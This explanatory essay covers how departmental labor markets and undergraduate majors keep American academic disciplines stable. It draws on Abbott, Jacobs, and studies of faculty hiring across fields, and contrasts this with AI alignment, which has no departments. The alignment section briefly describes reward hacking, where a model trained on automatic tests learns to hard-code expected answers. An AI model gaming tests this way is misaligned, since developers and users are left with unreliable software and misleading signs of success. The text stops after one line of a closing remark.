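# Departmental labor markets, the survival of academic disciplines, and AI alignment's lack of departments

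## What are disciplines, departments and AI alignment?

An academic discipline is a field of knowledge, such as physics, history or sociology, with its own departments at many universities. Those departments train PhD students in the field and hire each other's graduates. A sociology department in Ohio that needs a professor will advertise nationally and usually appoint someone with a sociology PhD from another university. This national market is the departmental labor market. The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *Chaos of Disciplines* (2001) that this market, together with the undergraduate programs that departments teach, explains why the list of American disciplines has changed so little over the past century. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. It has developed mostly outside this system of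 departments and has no established academic job market of its own.

### Disciplines, departments, centers, programs and topics

The sociology department at the University of California, Berkeley has a chair, a budget, professors, a PhD program and an undergraduate major. The discipline of sociology is much larger. If Berkeley closed its department, the discipline would continue, because people with sociology PhDs would still find sociology jobs elsewhere.

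Jacobs (2013), in *In Defense of Disciplines*, defines a discipline as a broadly accepted field of study that has degree-granting departments at a large number of colleges and universities. This definition depends on how widespread a field is, whatever its intellectual standing, so it gives some odd-looking results. Astronomy is one of the oldest sciences and has its own department at Berkeley, but Jacobs counts it as less securely established than physics because only 119 American institutions offered a bachelor's degree in astronomy or astrophysics in 2009, against more than 800 for physics. In an encyclopedia article on the concept of a discipline, Hammarfelt asks where anyone could draw such a line, and whether classical languages would stop being a discipline if enough universities dropped them. That is a fair objection to any exact cutoff, but it is easier to answer the practical question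 of whether someone with a PhD in a field can expect to find professorships advertised under its name.

Unlike a department, a research center brings together people most of whom already hold posts in departments. Berkeley has a center devoted to problems of AI alignment, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which dates from 2016. CHAI (2022) describes it as a multi-site center with its headquarters at Berkeley and branches at Michigan and Cornell. Its founder, Stuart Russell, is a professor of computer science, and his professorship comes from his department rather than from CHAI.

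The University of California has written this division of labor into its rules. Under *Regents Policy 2307* (1993), an "organized research unit" gets no budgeted faculty positions and confers no professorial titles unless the university's president authorizes an exception. It must involve at least two departments, and it may not duplicate the research aims of an existing one. The university's *Research Units* adds that such a unit needs special permission to offer courses for credit. Units that span several campuses get five-year terms and close automatically at the end of a term unless they request and pass a review. A successful one typically lasts fifteen years. Campuses can approve other centers on their own terms, so these rules do not cover every center. But they show that a large university treats departments as permanent until someone closes them and requires research units to keep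 justifying their existence.

Jacobs writes in a summary of his book that interdisciplinary centers, institutes and programs far outnumber departments at the major research universities. However, they typically lack control over hiring professors.

An interdisciplinary program organizes teaching, whereas a center organizes research. Berkeley undergraduates, for instance, can major in American studies, which combines history and literature with other fields such as art and architecture. James Ratcliff notes in *The Academic Major* that these programs often rely on related disciplines for their teachers. A course on women's literature may be an elective for English majors and a requirement for women's studies majors, and an English professor may well teach it.

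A degree in a subject is weaker evidence of the subject's standing than it looks. Jacobs checked the websites of 383 colleges and universities and found 147 that offered a degree in biochemistry. Only 21 percent of those had a separate biochemistry department. The rest offered the degree through chemistry, chemistry and biology jointly, or some other combination.

A research topic is looser still. It is a question or set of questions that people in any department can work on. Psychologists, economists, sociologists and anthropologists all study schooling without needing each other's permission. A topic doesn't automatically come with posts, degrees or a budget, although a fashionable one may attract all three.

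### The academic career and who pays for it

A research career at an American university begins with a PhD, which commonly takes five to seven years and ends with a dissertation written under a professor's supervision. In the sciences, many graduates then work for several years as postdoctoral researchers, or postdocs, in an established researcher's group. These jobs are temporary and usually depend on grant money. Most people who want to be professors do not get past the next step, which is being hired for a tenure-track post. A department with a vacancy advertises the post, and its professors read the applications, interview a few candidates and recommend one to the dean.

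The successful candidate becomes an assistant professor and has about six years to build a record of research and teaching. The department then asks outside experts for letters about the work and votes on whether to grant tenure. University committees and administrators review the vote. Tenure is a continuing appointment that the university can end only on limited grounds, such as serious misconduct or a financial emergency. An assistant professor who is denied tenure normally has to leave.

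The department is involved in nearly all of this, which is one reason scholars care about having their own. Jacobs describes problems that can arise when they share one with another field. They have to persuade colleagues from the other field that a young candidate deserves the job. Their chair may also come from that field, and may lack the personal contacts that help in soliciting tenure letters or judging how far to trust a recommendation.

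Each tenure-track post requires a faculty line, a funded, continuing post for a professor that the university usually assigns to a department. A line may commit the university to paying a salary for thirty years or more, so deans grant them carefully. When a professor retires, the dean may let the department fill the line again or may move it elsewhere. Research grants can pay for postdocs, equipment and a center's staff, but they run out after a few years. A permanent professor needs steadier funding, either from the university's regular budget or from an endowment, a gift that the university invests to earn returns it can spend.

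Much of the steadier money comes from students. They pay tuition, and state funding for public universities often depends partly on enrollment. This money goes to the university rather than directly to the departments that teach the classes, and administrators consider enrollments, among other things, when they decide which departments may hire. A department with overflowing courses has a better case for another professor than one with nine majors.

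Even a prestigious discipline like physics often lacks its own department. In Jacobs's sample, 70 percent of institutions offered a bachelor's degree in physics, but only 45 percent had a stand-alone physics department. At the others that offered the degree, physicists shared a department, most often with astronomers. Jacobs attributes this to small enrollments, which make separate departments hard for small colleges to afford. Physics has some protection because many students from other departments take a course or two to meet a general science requirement.

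Broader evidence also links student demand to the growth of fields. *The Market Model and the Growth and Decline of Academic Fields* (Brint, Proctor and colleagues, 2012) used the catalogs of 286 four-year colleges and universities to track which fields gained or lost a place in their departments, schools and degree programs between 1980 and 2000. Growth in a field's presence was strongly associated with growth in the number of students taking degrees in it. It was also strongly associated with donors' preferences, although the donor data covered only the 1990s. The associations with graduates' earnings and changes in federal research funding were much weaker. The influence between student numbers and a field's presence probably runs both ways, as the researchers recognize, since a college that opens a new program also gives students something new to choose. The weak association with federal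 funding is surprising, because research money might be expected to do more to win a field a lasting place on campus.

### How the American department and major arose

Disciplines are older than American departments. Hammarfelt traces their modern form to Germany in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when areas of learning separated from the old professional faculties of law, medicine and theology. German universities did not have departments in the American sense. *Reconstructing the University*, a chapter in Keith Tribe's *Constructing Economic Science* (2022), describes an apprenticeship system in which one senior professor represented a whole discipline, supported by junior staff. Americans who admired German research created departments through what the chapter calls a "productive misunderstanding" of the German system. Each department was meant to contain several specialists,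 who could advance by developing their own specialisms without waiting to take over the whole subject.

This happened between roughly 1870 and 1915. Johns Hopkins University opened in 1876 under Daniel Coit Gilman, and the University of Chicago followed in the early 1890s under William Rainey Harper. Brint and colleagues name both men among the university builders who encouraged the change, and date the disciplines' arrival in the American curriculum to between 1870 and 1910. The historian Emily Levine writes that the American model merged the German research university with the English undergraduate college. The same professors could therefore do research, train PhD students and teach undergraduates.

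The undergraduate major developed in the same decades. Earlier in the nineteenth century, most students at an American college took most of their courses together. Ratcliff finds the first use of the word "major" in the Johns Hopkins catalog for 1877–78, where it meant a two-year course of specialized study, while a "minor" took one year. Many colleges were then moving to a free elective system, which let students assemble a degree from almost any courses. Majors restored some order by having students choose a main subject, whose professors decided which courses it required.

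Early departments were small. Jacobs found that in 1936, two decades after the department system had taken shape, separate sociology departments most often had just one professor, and the largest in the country had ten. Economics and mathematics departments also most often had a single member. Large departments with many specialists are mostly a product of the growth of universities after the Second World War.

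Brint and colleagues, citing Abbott, call the discipline-based department an American invention that spread only gradually to Europe and Asia. Abbott's argument about why disciplines last is therefore about the United States, and it needs some care when applied elsewhere.

### Andrew Abbott and *Chaos of Disciplines*

Abbott took his PhD in sociology at the University of Chicago in 1982, taught at Rutgers University for thirteen years and returned to Chicago in 1991. His earlier book, *The System of Professions* (1988), is about how occupations develop and compete for control over kinds of work, as doctors and nurses do. According to his university biography, he led the social science division of Chicago's undergraduate college from 1993 to 1996 and chaired the sociology department, which hires faculty, from 1999 to 2002. *Chaos of Disciplines* came out in 2001, while he was chair.

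The book argues that social scientists keep splitting over the same oppositions, such as quantitative against qualitative research, and that each camp then splits again along the same line, so old positions return and recombine under new names. It also gives an institutional explanation for why departments hardly change while these ideas shift, and that stability is the subject here.

### AI alignment

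Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing out its behavior rule by rule. During training, they adjust the system's internal settings, often many billions of numbers, until its outputs score well on some measure. That measure can be a poor substitute for what the developers want.

Suppose a company trains a model to write software and gives it a reward, a numerical score that steers the training, whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests. A program that contains the expected answers to those tests and fails on everything else gets the same reward as a correct program. If such programs are easier to produce, training may favor them and produce a model that is good at passing tests but unreliable at writing software. Researchers call this reward hacking and have seen it many times in real systems. Work on the problem includes designing rewards that are harder to exploit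 and finding ways to catch the behavior when a program is too long or complicated for a person to check.

CHAI is concerned with a more distant version of the same difficulty. According to its 2022 report, it aims for AI that people can still control when the systems match or exceed human decision-making. Its mission statement describes a "problem of control" in which people cannot predict the solutions that very capable systems will find, and some of those solutions may have bad consequences. Alignment is one part of AI safety, which also covers problems such as the deliberate misuse of AI.

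People do alignment research at companies that build AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; at independent nonprofits, such as Redwood Research and METR; at government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute; and at universities, mostly in computer science departments. New PhDs can go to companies or stay in universities. Four of CHAI's students finished their doctorates between May 2022 and April 2023, and CHAI's *Progress Report* lists their destinations as DeepMind, the Berkeley AI Research laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University and a new research company focused on AI safety.

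## How do faculty hiring and undergraduate teaching keep disciplines in place?

In 1920, large American universities had departments of history, economics, physics, chemistry and English. Those departments were all still there in 2000, although much of what they taught had changed. In "The Context of Disciplines", the fifth chapter of *Chaos of Disciplines*, Abbott explains this stability by how two things departments do, hiring professors and teaching undergraduates, help keep each other going. His explanation has little to do with whether economics or sociology is a sensible way to divide up the world.

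### How hiring and teaching support each other

Abbott calls this arrangement dual institutionalization. Disciplines organize both the national job market for professors and the internal structure of each university, since most universities have roughly the same departments. A historian who is unhappy in Iowa can look for a job in a history department in Texas, but she could almost never move to the economics department at her own university. Professors therefore change universities much more readily than disciplines, and a young historian has good reason to care what historians elsewhere think of her work.

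When a history department has a vacancy, its professors usually look for someone with a PhD in history, because they can judge the dissertation, know which graduate programs are strong and may well know the candidate's supervisor. Professors in graduate programs know this, so they train students to have a recognizable specialty, such as colonial Latin America, and to teach the introductory course. Some of those students become professors and look for the same things in the next round of candidates. History can persist as a discipline this way without anyone defending it, as long as each department prefers candidates its members know how to judge.

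Professors choose the candidate, but administrators decide whether the department gets a faculty line to fill, as Cantwell, Grossmann and Lucas (2021) stress in *The resilience of university departments in the United States*. The undergraduate major helps a department make its case, because it gives the department a claim to specialists that total enrollment alone does not. A student who majors in history might have to take ten history courses, several of them advanced, and the department can reasonably tell the dean that a seminar on medieval cities calls for a medievalist. If the same student only wanted one history course to meet a general requirement, a temporary lecturer could teach it.

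Colleges needed fewer specialists in English as fewer students majored in it. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, English majors earned 7.6 percent of American bachelor's degrees in 1970 and 4.2 percent in 1997, and their number fell from 64,342 to 49,345. Colleges still taught literature, but fewer students took it beyond the introductory level, so demand for specialists fell sharply. The essay describes a similar problem for PhDs in pure mathematics, who could not find tenure-track jobs even though colleges still needed people to teach mathematics.

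Abbott's arguments about faculty hiring and undergraduate majors fit together as a loop. Students who choose a major help its department win faculty positions. Those jobs are for people with PhDs in the discipline, so the prospect of getting one attracts people to PhD programs, which supply the next professors to teach the major. Other universities offer the same majors and hire in the same disciplines, so a history graduate from one can apply to a PhD program at another, and a new PhD can apply for jobs at hundreds of institutions. Brint and colleagues, who cite Abbott on both hiring and majors, add that the disciplines gave professors some independence from the market and the state by setting their own standards of research and scholarship.

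Abbott also gives an intellectual reason for the disciplines' survival. Nobody can read everything, and membership in a discipline gives a scholar an accepted reason to leave most of it unread. An economist can write about marriage without mastering the anthropology of kinship, and other economists will rarely complain. Someone who studies marriage from every angle has no obvious place to stop reading.

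This loop is a better explanation of why a list of departments lasts than of why American universities ended up with this particular list. If they had set up departments of population and of cities in 1900, with majors and PhD programs to match, the same loop would presumably be protecting those today. The loop protects a department's existence only if enough students take its courses and enough other universities hire its PhDs. It doesn't guarantee the department's size, as the English figures show.

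### What happens when one university leaves

Abbott concludes from the hiring half of the loop that a university that abandons the standard disciplines deprives its PhD graduates of an academic future. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a country has 500 colleges and universities, each with departments of economics, political science and sociology. Each institution hires one new professor a year across the three fields, so there are 500 openings a year. Only 50 of the institutions train PhDs, and each graduates 20 a year, for a total of 1,000. On average, then, half of each university's graduates become professors.

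Now suppose one of the 50, Northfield, replaces its three departments with a Department of Urban Problems. The new department is excellent. Its students learn some economics, politics and sociology and apply them to housing, crime and transport. It still produces 20 PhDs a year, but the only department of urban problems with a vacancy is Northfield's own, which hires one person a year. The other 499 institutions need people to teach microeconomics or the sociology of the family, and they have 980 conventional PhDs to choose from. If they hire one Northfield graduate a year between them, Northfield's PhDs have a one in ten chance of a professorship, down from one in two before the change.

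Prospective students will notice, and many of the best will go elsewhere. Professors who want good PhD students may follow them. An assistant professor who fails to get tenure at Northfield, or wants to live somewhere else, has to persuade an economics or sociology department that she is really an economist or a sociologist.

If 100 of the 500 institutions make the change together, including 10 of the 50 that train PhDs, the new field has 100 openings and 200 new PhDs a year. Half of those PhDs can become professors, just as before. The degree is no better than it was when only Northfield had made the change, but more institutions now want people who hold it. This is a coordination problem, in which a change that might suit everyone puts whoever goes first at a disadvantage.

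There is some evidence that departments penalize unusual training. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025) covers 32,977 professors who started their first posts between 2005 and 2018. Those whose doctoral research crossed fields had more trouble getting posts at the top universities in their own disciplines. Only 13 percent of the whole sample started at a university in the top tenth for their subfield. Everyone in the sample had found a professorship, so the study cannot show how many interdisciplinary PhDs found none. It also measures how interdisciplinary a person's research was, and interdisciplinary research is a milder handicap than a degree whose name no hiring committee recognizes. The finding is consistent with the Northfield example but gives little indication of how large the penalty would be.

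The example also leaves out some ways around the problem. Northfield could keep awarding PhDs in economics and sociology within its new department. A very prestigious university could probably place some of its graduates whatever field their degrees were in. And the penalty matters less in a field where most PhDs take jobs in industry or government.

The biggest gap in this explanation concerns the 450 institutions that train no PhDs. If disciplines survived only because PhD graduates need jobs, these colleges should be free to organize themselves however they liked, and most should look much stranger than they do. Part of the reason they don't may be that their professors trained in disciplines and may want to move one day, and their undergraduates may want to enter conventional PhD programs. Still, these constraints seem weaker than the ones on Northfield.

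### The University of Tulsa's attempt

In April 2019 the University of Tulsa, a private university in Oklahoma with about four thousand students, announced a plan called True Commitment. It closed roughly 40 percent of the university's degree programs. It would also have merged the sixteen arts and sciences departments into four divisions, such as one combining the humanities with social justice and another that included ecology and the environment. Division heads would have replaced the department chairs. The fullest account of what followed is *Interdisciplinarity's Shared Governance Problem*, published by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and written from the perspective of the Tulsa faculty who fought the plan.

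Within days, the arts and sciences college set up a task force to examine the proposal. In November, the faculty voted no confidence in the president and the provost, the university's chief academic officer. After nine months, the task force reported its finding that divisions would hurt faculty morale, weaken academic freedom and cause more students to leave. The university dropped the divisions in 2020, and by the summer of 2021 it had a new administration and a new strategic plan.

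The Tulsa case fits Abbott's argument only loosely. According to the article, the faculty's campaign saved the departments, and the harms it lists do not include the job prospects of Tulsa's PhD graduates. Tulsa was also not trying to found a new field of knowledge. The planning committee's report promoted the divisions partly as a way to save money on department chairs and overlapping courses. The committee had also received pamphlets from EAB, a consulting firm, that recommended having professors teach across several programs as needed. A university could do that while still hiring people with ordinary PhDs.

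One hypothetical case in the article does bear on Abbott's point. A university hires a sociologist into its division of ecology, environment and sustainability. When she comes up for tenure, there may be no other sociologists on campus competent to judge her work. Over time she may stop thinking of herself as a sociologist. She would presumably also find it harder to get hired by a sociology department elsewhere, although that inference is not in the article. Here the national job market affects a university's internal organization through its professors' careers, even if no PhD student is involved.

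Tulsa is also an odd case to generalize from. Cantwell and colleagues point out that it had a large endowment for its size and that enrollment had not fallen, so its administration chose to restructure without financial pressure. They suspect that researchers pay too much attention to dramatic episodes like this one, even though most American universities change slowly.

Some institutions have gone further than Tulsa and stuck with it. The AAUP article mentions Goucher College, which is organized around multidisciplinary centers, and Plymouth State University, which has academic "clusters". Axios' *Colleges are upending majors* (2019) describes Olin College, a Massachusetts engineering school with only three broad majors, and a college within Arizona State University that has eliminated departments entirely. Olin fits the Northfield example well because it teaches undergraduates and has no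 PhDs to place. Arizona State is harder to explain because it is a large research university with many doctoral students. Yet it has changed its organization more than its degrees. Its School of Human Evolution and Social Change, for example, awards a PhD in anthropology, which anthropologists in other states recognize. A university can apparently do without the usual departments with only modest harm to its graduates, as long as it keeps the usual names on their doctorates. That leaves a narrower and probably stronger version of Abbott's claim, which is that a single university cannot easily give up the credential.

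### Europe, and what it would take to change the system

Abbott compares the American department system with three European systems that lacked it. In nineteenth-century Germany, a field of learning centered on individual professors. French research clustered around particular people and projects, and the old English universities organized themselves around colleges whose members taught undergraduates together. All three systems produced plenty of scholarship, but none had a single kind of unit that controlled research fields, academic careers, faculty hiring and undergraduate courses all at once, as the American department does.

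The German system of single senior professors that *Reconstructing the University* describes presumably made it easier for a university to recognize a new subject, since it only had to create one chair. But the subject then depended heavily on the person who held that chair and on whoever appointed the successor. An American discipline, by contrast, has hundreds of departments and can lose a few without much harm.

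The contrast has weakened as American-style departments have spread abroad, but it still matters for Abbott's argument because it shows that modern research can exist without departments. Americans could in principle organize universities differently, though he claims they cannot make the change one university at a time.

He thinks a change in academic careers across the whole system could break the pattern. He still held this view in a 2002 essay, *The Disciplines and the Future*, where he saw little chance that the disciplines would change much unless the social structure of the university did. New enthusiasm for interdisciplinary work would not be enough, because American universities had seen it before, and the fields it produced have mostly had to exist between departments or return to them.

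One slow change of this kind may already be under way. Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024) note in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* that the share of university teachers in full-time posts has fallen steadily over five decades. If temporary lecturers teach most of a department's courses, the department can take on many new majors without adding a professorship, which removes one link in the loop. But this shift is easy to overstate. Cantwell and colleagues report that tenure-track posts are not necessarily shrinking in number, even as temporary ones multiply. Departments also usually hire their own temporary lecturers, so a history department hires the temporary historians.

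### Cartels and copying

Like Abbott, the social theorist Stephen Turner looks for the answer in jobs. In a 2000 essay that Jacobs discusses, he compares disciplines to cartels, groups of producers that agree to control a market. The producers are a discipline's departments, and the product is the PhDs they train. Departments hire each other's PhDs and turn away job-seekers trained outside the discipline. Turner argues that this internal labor market makes a field a discipline. A field without one cannot control who gets to work in it, which he thinks is why interdisciplinary programs so often fail.

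Turner means this only partly as an insult. He worries that disciplines can fossilize, but he also sees a benefit in having many people train in much the same way, because they can judge each other's work and compare the rigor of graduate programs. Five economists on a hiring committee may disagree about a candidate, but they will at least agree on what an identification strategy is and whether the candidate's works.

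Unlike an oil cartel, which holds back production to keep the price up, PhD programs turn out many more graduates than there are professorships, and this weakens the bargaining position of the people they train. A closer comparison might be a club whose members admit only people who have apprenticed with another member, but take on far too many apprentices because apprentices are useful. The exclusion is also less complete than the word "cartel" implies. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore, in *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, found that 37 percent of professors at American PhD-granting universities work in a different field from the one in which they earned their doctorate, although they divide academia finely, into 116 fields.

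Jacobs finds Turner's account a good start but thinks it doesn't explain how a discipline first gets an internal labor market, since a cartel of only a few departments is of little use, or how it keeps universities willing to fund its departments. To fill these gaps, he uses institutional isomorphism, a theory of organizations that Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell proposed in 1983. Organizations tend to copy respected ones when it is hard to measure whether they are doing a good job, as it is for universities. If a new college has no history department, for example, it will constantly have to explain itself to parents, donors and accrediting agencies.

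Jacobs argues that copying between universities favors broad subjects. A field spreads to every campus only if nearly every campus has a use for it, so a would-be discipline benefits from claiming a wide range of topics. Physics is broad enough to spread this way, but astronomy is not quite. On this account, disciplines are broad because narrow ones could not have built a national job market.

This theory explains why hundreds of colleges that train no PhDs still have the standard departments, which Abbott's hiring argument handles poorly. It also fits Tulsa better. The faculty task force there called a structure based on departments "the gold standard of the best colleges and universities". This appeal to what respectable institutions do would be persuasive even at a university with no doctoral students.

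But universities could also copy each other in abolishing departments. EAB was distributing what amounted to a template for doing so, and one critic at Tulsa called the plan a "revolution by template". If imitation were the main force, a few admired universities could start a general move away from departments by going first. Their PhD graduates would struggle until enough others followed, if Abbott is right. It is hard to tell which explanation is correct because so few admired universities have tried. That scarcity is some evidence for Abbott, but it could also mean that nobody has given them a reason to try.

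Departments may also last simply because tenured professors stay for so long. Cantwell and colleagues, using data on faculty at American research universities, found that department sizes change slowly and seem to respond more to how much research a department produces than to whether grants are available. They attribute much of this to inertia, since universities give new posts to the units they already have. That probably explains much of what happens over five or ten years. Over a century, though, every post falls vacant several times, and the university could give it to a different field each time. Inertia alone doesn't explain why departments last that long, but Abbott's loop helps explain it, because each generation of professors has a reason to hire another like itself.

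### Measuring whether a field can replace its own professors

The loop suggests a simple calculation. A discipline keeps itself going if each professor, over a whole career, trains at least one person who becomes a professor in the same discipline. The reproduction ratio is the average number of such successors, and it has three parts:

R = N × p × s

N is the number of PhDs a professor trains in a career, p is the share of them who become professors in any field, and s is the share of those professors who stay in the field they trained in. Suppose the average professor trains eight PhDs, a quarter of them become professors, and 60 percent of those stay in the field. Then R is 8 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 1.2, and the field can replace its faculty and grow a little. If only 40 percent stay, R falls to 0.8, and the faculty will shrink unless the field hires outsiders.

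The best-known attempt to measure something like this is *Too Many Ph.D. Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (2013), by Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue. They borrowed the basic reproduction number from epidemiology, where it means how many people one infected person goes on to infect, and calculated that an American engineering professor trains 7.8 PhDs in a career. Roy and colleagues later repeated the exercise for 2006 to 2021 and got 8.1. The method is to divide the number of engineering PhDs awarded in a year by the number of tenured and tenure-track professors, then multiply by twenty, the estimated length of an average career in years.

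Both papers also give a share of graduates who can become professors, 12.8 percent in the first and 12.4 percent in the second. These shares are calculated from the number of graduates per professor, so they are not measured values of p. If the number of professorships stays constant, each professor leaves one vacancy, which one graduate in 7.8, or 12.8 percent, can fill. As a blogger at Discover objected, the calculation also treats every PhD as a would-be professor, when many graduates would rather do something else. A low share could mean fierce competition for posts or many graduates happily working in industry.

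The figures for N are still useful because they show how large the other two terms must be for a field to replace itself. In computer science, Roy and colleagues' numbers imply about eight PhDs per career. According to Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore, 31 percent of the computer science PhDs who became professors at PhD-granting universities work in other fields, so s is about 0.69 and R is roughly 5.5 times p. If 18 percent of computer science PhDs become professors somewhere, the field just replaces itself. If 10 percent do, R is about 0.55, and nearly half of the field's posts will have to go to people from outside or stay empty.

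The value of N depends heavily on how a field is defined. Roy and colleagues put N at 17.3 for environmental engineering but only 3.7 for departments that combine civil and environmental engineering. Professors in the first group are unlikely to train nearly five times as many students as those in the second. Universities can report much the same people under different headings, and when Roy and colleagues pooled these two categories with civil engineering, N was 6.3. The same problem will affect a young field that shares its departments with an older one, since universities may count its professors under one name and its students under another.

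The terms also depend on each other. If professors retire later, each has time to train more PhDs, so N rises, but positions open less often, so p falls. *A dynamical model of the U.S. mathematics graduate degree pipeline* (2026) notes that longer careers mechanically reduce the number of openings for newcomers. It also cites earlier work that concludes, as Larson and colleagues do, that universities could absorb all the PhDs they train only if the number of professorships grew exponentially.

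A strong field can have a ratio below one. In a field of constant size the ratio cannot exceed one, because there are only as many vacancies as departing professors, and each hire from another field lowers it. Economics departments get 22 percent of their professors from other fields, so with a constant number of posts their ratio would be about 0.78. Yet business and public policy schools employ many economists, and economics departments could fill all their vacancies with economists if they wanted to.

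Abbott's argument bears most directly on s, the share who stay in their field, because people can stay only if departments have posts in that field. If a field trains eight PhDs per professor and two of the eight become professors, its ratio will still be close to zero if nearly all the posts are in other fields' departments. The field can still survive if other disciplines keep supplying it with people. International affairs gets 96 percent of its professors from other fields, so it is not reproducing itself in Turner's sense, but it still has its own departments and students.

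## Do departments in fact hire from their own discipline?

If Abbott is right about the departmental labor market, most sociology professors should have PhDs in sociology, and most history professors in history. Two large datasets appear to conflict on this, though much of the difference comes from what each counts as a field. In a 2004 survey, more than nine in ten professors in some disciplines held degrees in the discipline they taught. In data covering 2011 to 2023, more than a third of professors work outside the field of their PhD.

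### The 2004 survey

In a 2009 article in the Annual Review of Sociology, Jerry Jacobs and Scott Frickel used data from the 2004 National Study of Postsecondary Faculty, a federal survey of people who teach at American colleges and universities. They found that over 90 percent of sociologists, economists and political scientists at four-year institutions had degrees in their own field, compared with 58 percent of computer scientists.

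In his book, Jacobs treats hiring from within the discipline as a measure of a field's independence. A field whose departments fill every opening with its own PhDs has, he writes, "a great degree of autonomy and authority". Computer science scored poorly on this measure in 2004, but given the field's money and prestige, its youth seems a likelier explanation than a lack of independence. The first computer science departments hired mathematicians and engineers because there were few computer science PhDs, and someone who joined at thirty in 1975 could still have been teaching in 2004. A low share of same-field PhDs can mean that a field is open to outsiders or just that it is young, and a survey from a single year cannot easily separate the two.

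### Import and export rates

Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore used a census of tenure-track faculty rather than a survey. The census recorded where and when each professor earned a PhD, but not in which department, so they filled that in from dissertation records, researchers' online profiles and the affiliations printed on publications. Their data cover 107,039 professors in 12,832 departments at more than 430 PhD-granting universities. They grouped their 116 fields into ten broad domains, such as engineering and the humanities. While 37 percent of the professors work outside the field of their PhD, only 17 percent work outside its domain.

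About 40 percent of these professors earned their degree or hold their post in a department that covers more than one field, which complicates the count. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore count a hire as interdisciplinary only if the old and new departments have no field in common, so a computer science PhD who joins a joint department of computer science and biology does not count. Under a looser definition in their appendix, which includes anyone whose new department covers at least one field that is new to them, about half of the professors hired after 2011 crossed fields.

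The import rate and the export rate describe these moves from the point of view of one field. Let H be the number of professors in the field's departments, T the number of the field's PhDs who are professors in any field, and B the number who belong to both groups, meaning that they trained in the field and work in it. Then:

Import rate = (H − B) / H

Export rate = (T − B) / T

The share of new professors who stay in their field, which appeared as s in the reproduction ratio, is one minus the export rate.

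Suppose there are only two fields, mathematics with 100 professors and statistics with 20. Ten people with mathematics PhDs teach statistics, and ten with statistics PhDs teach mathematics. In mathematics, H and T are both 100 and B is 90, so the import and export rates are both 10 percent. In statistics, H and T are both 20 and B is 10, so both rates are 50 percent. The same twenty people account for the rates in both fields, but statistics looks five times as open as mathematics because it is a fifth of the size.

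The exchange can also be uneven. If only two statisticians teach mathematics and mathematicians hold the other eight posts, mathematics imports 2 percent of its professors and exports about 9 percent of its PhDs. Statistics still imports half its professors but now exports only two of its twelve PhDs, or 17 percent.

The real figures vary widely. The table gives some of Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's results. The last column is the share of professors who work in the department that trained them.

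| Field | Professors | Import rate | Export rate | Hired by own PhD department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 2,022 | 18% | 23% | 1.5% |
| Sociology | 1,995 | 22% | 30% | 1.9% |
| Economics | 2,139 | 22% | 43% | 2.3% |
| Computer science | 4,642 | 28% | 31% | 6.0% |
| Information science | 849 | 70% | 57% | 4.6% |
| Communication | 1,338 | 34% | 37% | 2.5% |
| Finance | 844 | 69% | 46% | 1.4% |
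| Public policy | 762 | 81% | 78% | 4.3% |
| Social work | 1,583 | 21% | 10% | 8.8% |
| Nursing | 2,657 | 14% | 4% | 34.9% |

### Why the two rates rise together

If fields are separate labor markets, and people move between them when one is overcrowded, we might expect a field with too many PhDs to send many of them to other fields. It would take in hardly anyone from outside, since it has plenty of candidates of its own. A field with too few PhDs would do the reverse.

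Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore found instead that fields with high export rates tend to have high import rates too, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A correlation of 1 would mean that the 116 fields rank in the same order on both rates. They conclude that fields are more like overlapping regions of a map, with people moving between them in both directions. They compare this to what economists call intra-industry trade, as when France and Germany sell each other cars.

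The correlation is high partly because both formulas contain B, so if H and T are about the same size, the two rates must be similar too. Computer science has 4,642 professors, and 4,813 people with computer science PhDs are professors somewhere, so its rates of 28 and 31 percent were bound to be close. The correlation mostly reflects the fact that H and T are fairly close in most fields. That is still informative, because it means few fields supply many more professors than they employ.

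The export rate is much weaker evidence of whether there are too many PhDs, because the data include only people who became professors at universities that grant PhDs. A chemist who cannot find a post in chemistry and goes to work for a drug company does not count as an export, and neither does one who teaches at a small college. Chemistry could therefore have far too many PhDs and still have a low export rate.

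Economics is one of the exceptions to the general balance. Economists working in other fields outnumber outsiders working in economics by about 39 for every 100 economics professors. These economists work mainly in management, finance, business administration and public policy. Educational psychology and comparative literature are even less balanced, with net outflows larger than their own faculties.

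Small fields tend to import a larger share of their professors, as with mathematics and statistics. Information science imports 70 percent, while computer science, which has more than five times as many professors, imports 28 percent. But the correlation between size and import rate is only −0.38, so size is a poor guide to any particular field. Music imports 16 percent of its 569 professors in the dataset, while biological sciences imports 69 percent of its 4,336.

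Similarity of topic is a better guide to which fields hire from each other. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore used a language model to turn the titles and abstracts of 22.5 million publications into lists of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects have similar numbers. They averaged the lists for each field and measured the distances between the averages. When the distance between two fields grows by one standard deviation, hiring between them falls by about 64 percent. Physicists and astronomers often work in each other's departments, as do chemists and biochemists, but most pairs of fields hire almost nobody from each other.

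This also applies to many of the moves between broad domains. The three most common are from electrical engineering to computer engineering, from computer engineering to electrical engineering, and from computer science to electrical engineering. They count as moves between domains because the classification puts electrical engineering under engineering and computer engineering under mathematics and computing. Some of the 17 percent who changed domain may therefore have moved only to a closely related field.

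### People who change fields often keep their topics

People hired by a department outside their PhD field may not change what they research. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore examined this by comparing what people published before and after their first tenure-track post. For each paper, they found the fifty most similar papers and recorded those papers' authors' fields. This gave each person a topic profile for before the job and another for after it. They then checked whether each profile was closer to the person's PhD field or to the field that hired them.

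Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore found that faculty hired outside their PhD field are often "relabeled rather than retrained". Of these faculty, 77.5 percent kept publishing on the same field's topics throughout. The largest group, 42.9 percent, were already publishing on the hiring field's topics before they got the job, as someone with a physics PhD might who had always written about galaxies and then joined an astronomy department. Another 34.5 percent kept to the topics of their PhD field, as an economist might after joining a business school. Another 20 percent switched topics, about two-thirds of them toward the field that hired them and the rest back toward their PhD field.

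I would expect this to overstate how little retraining goes on.

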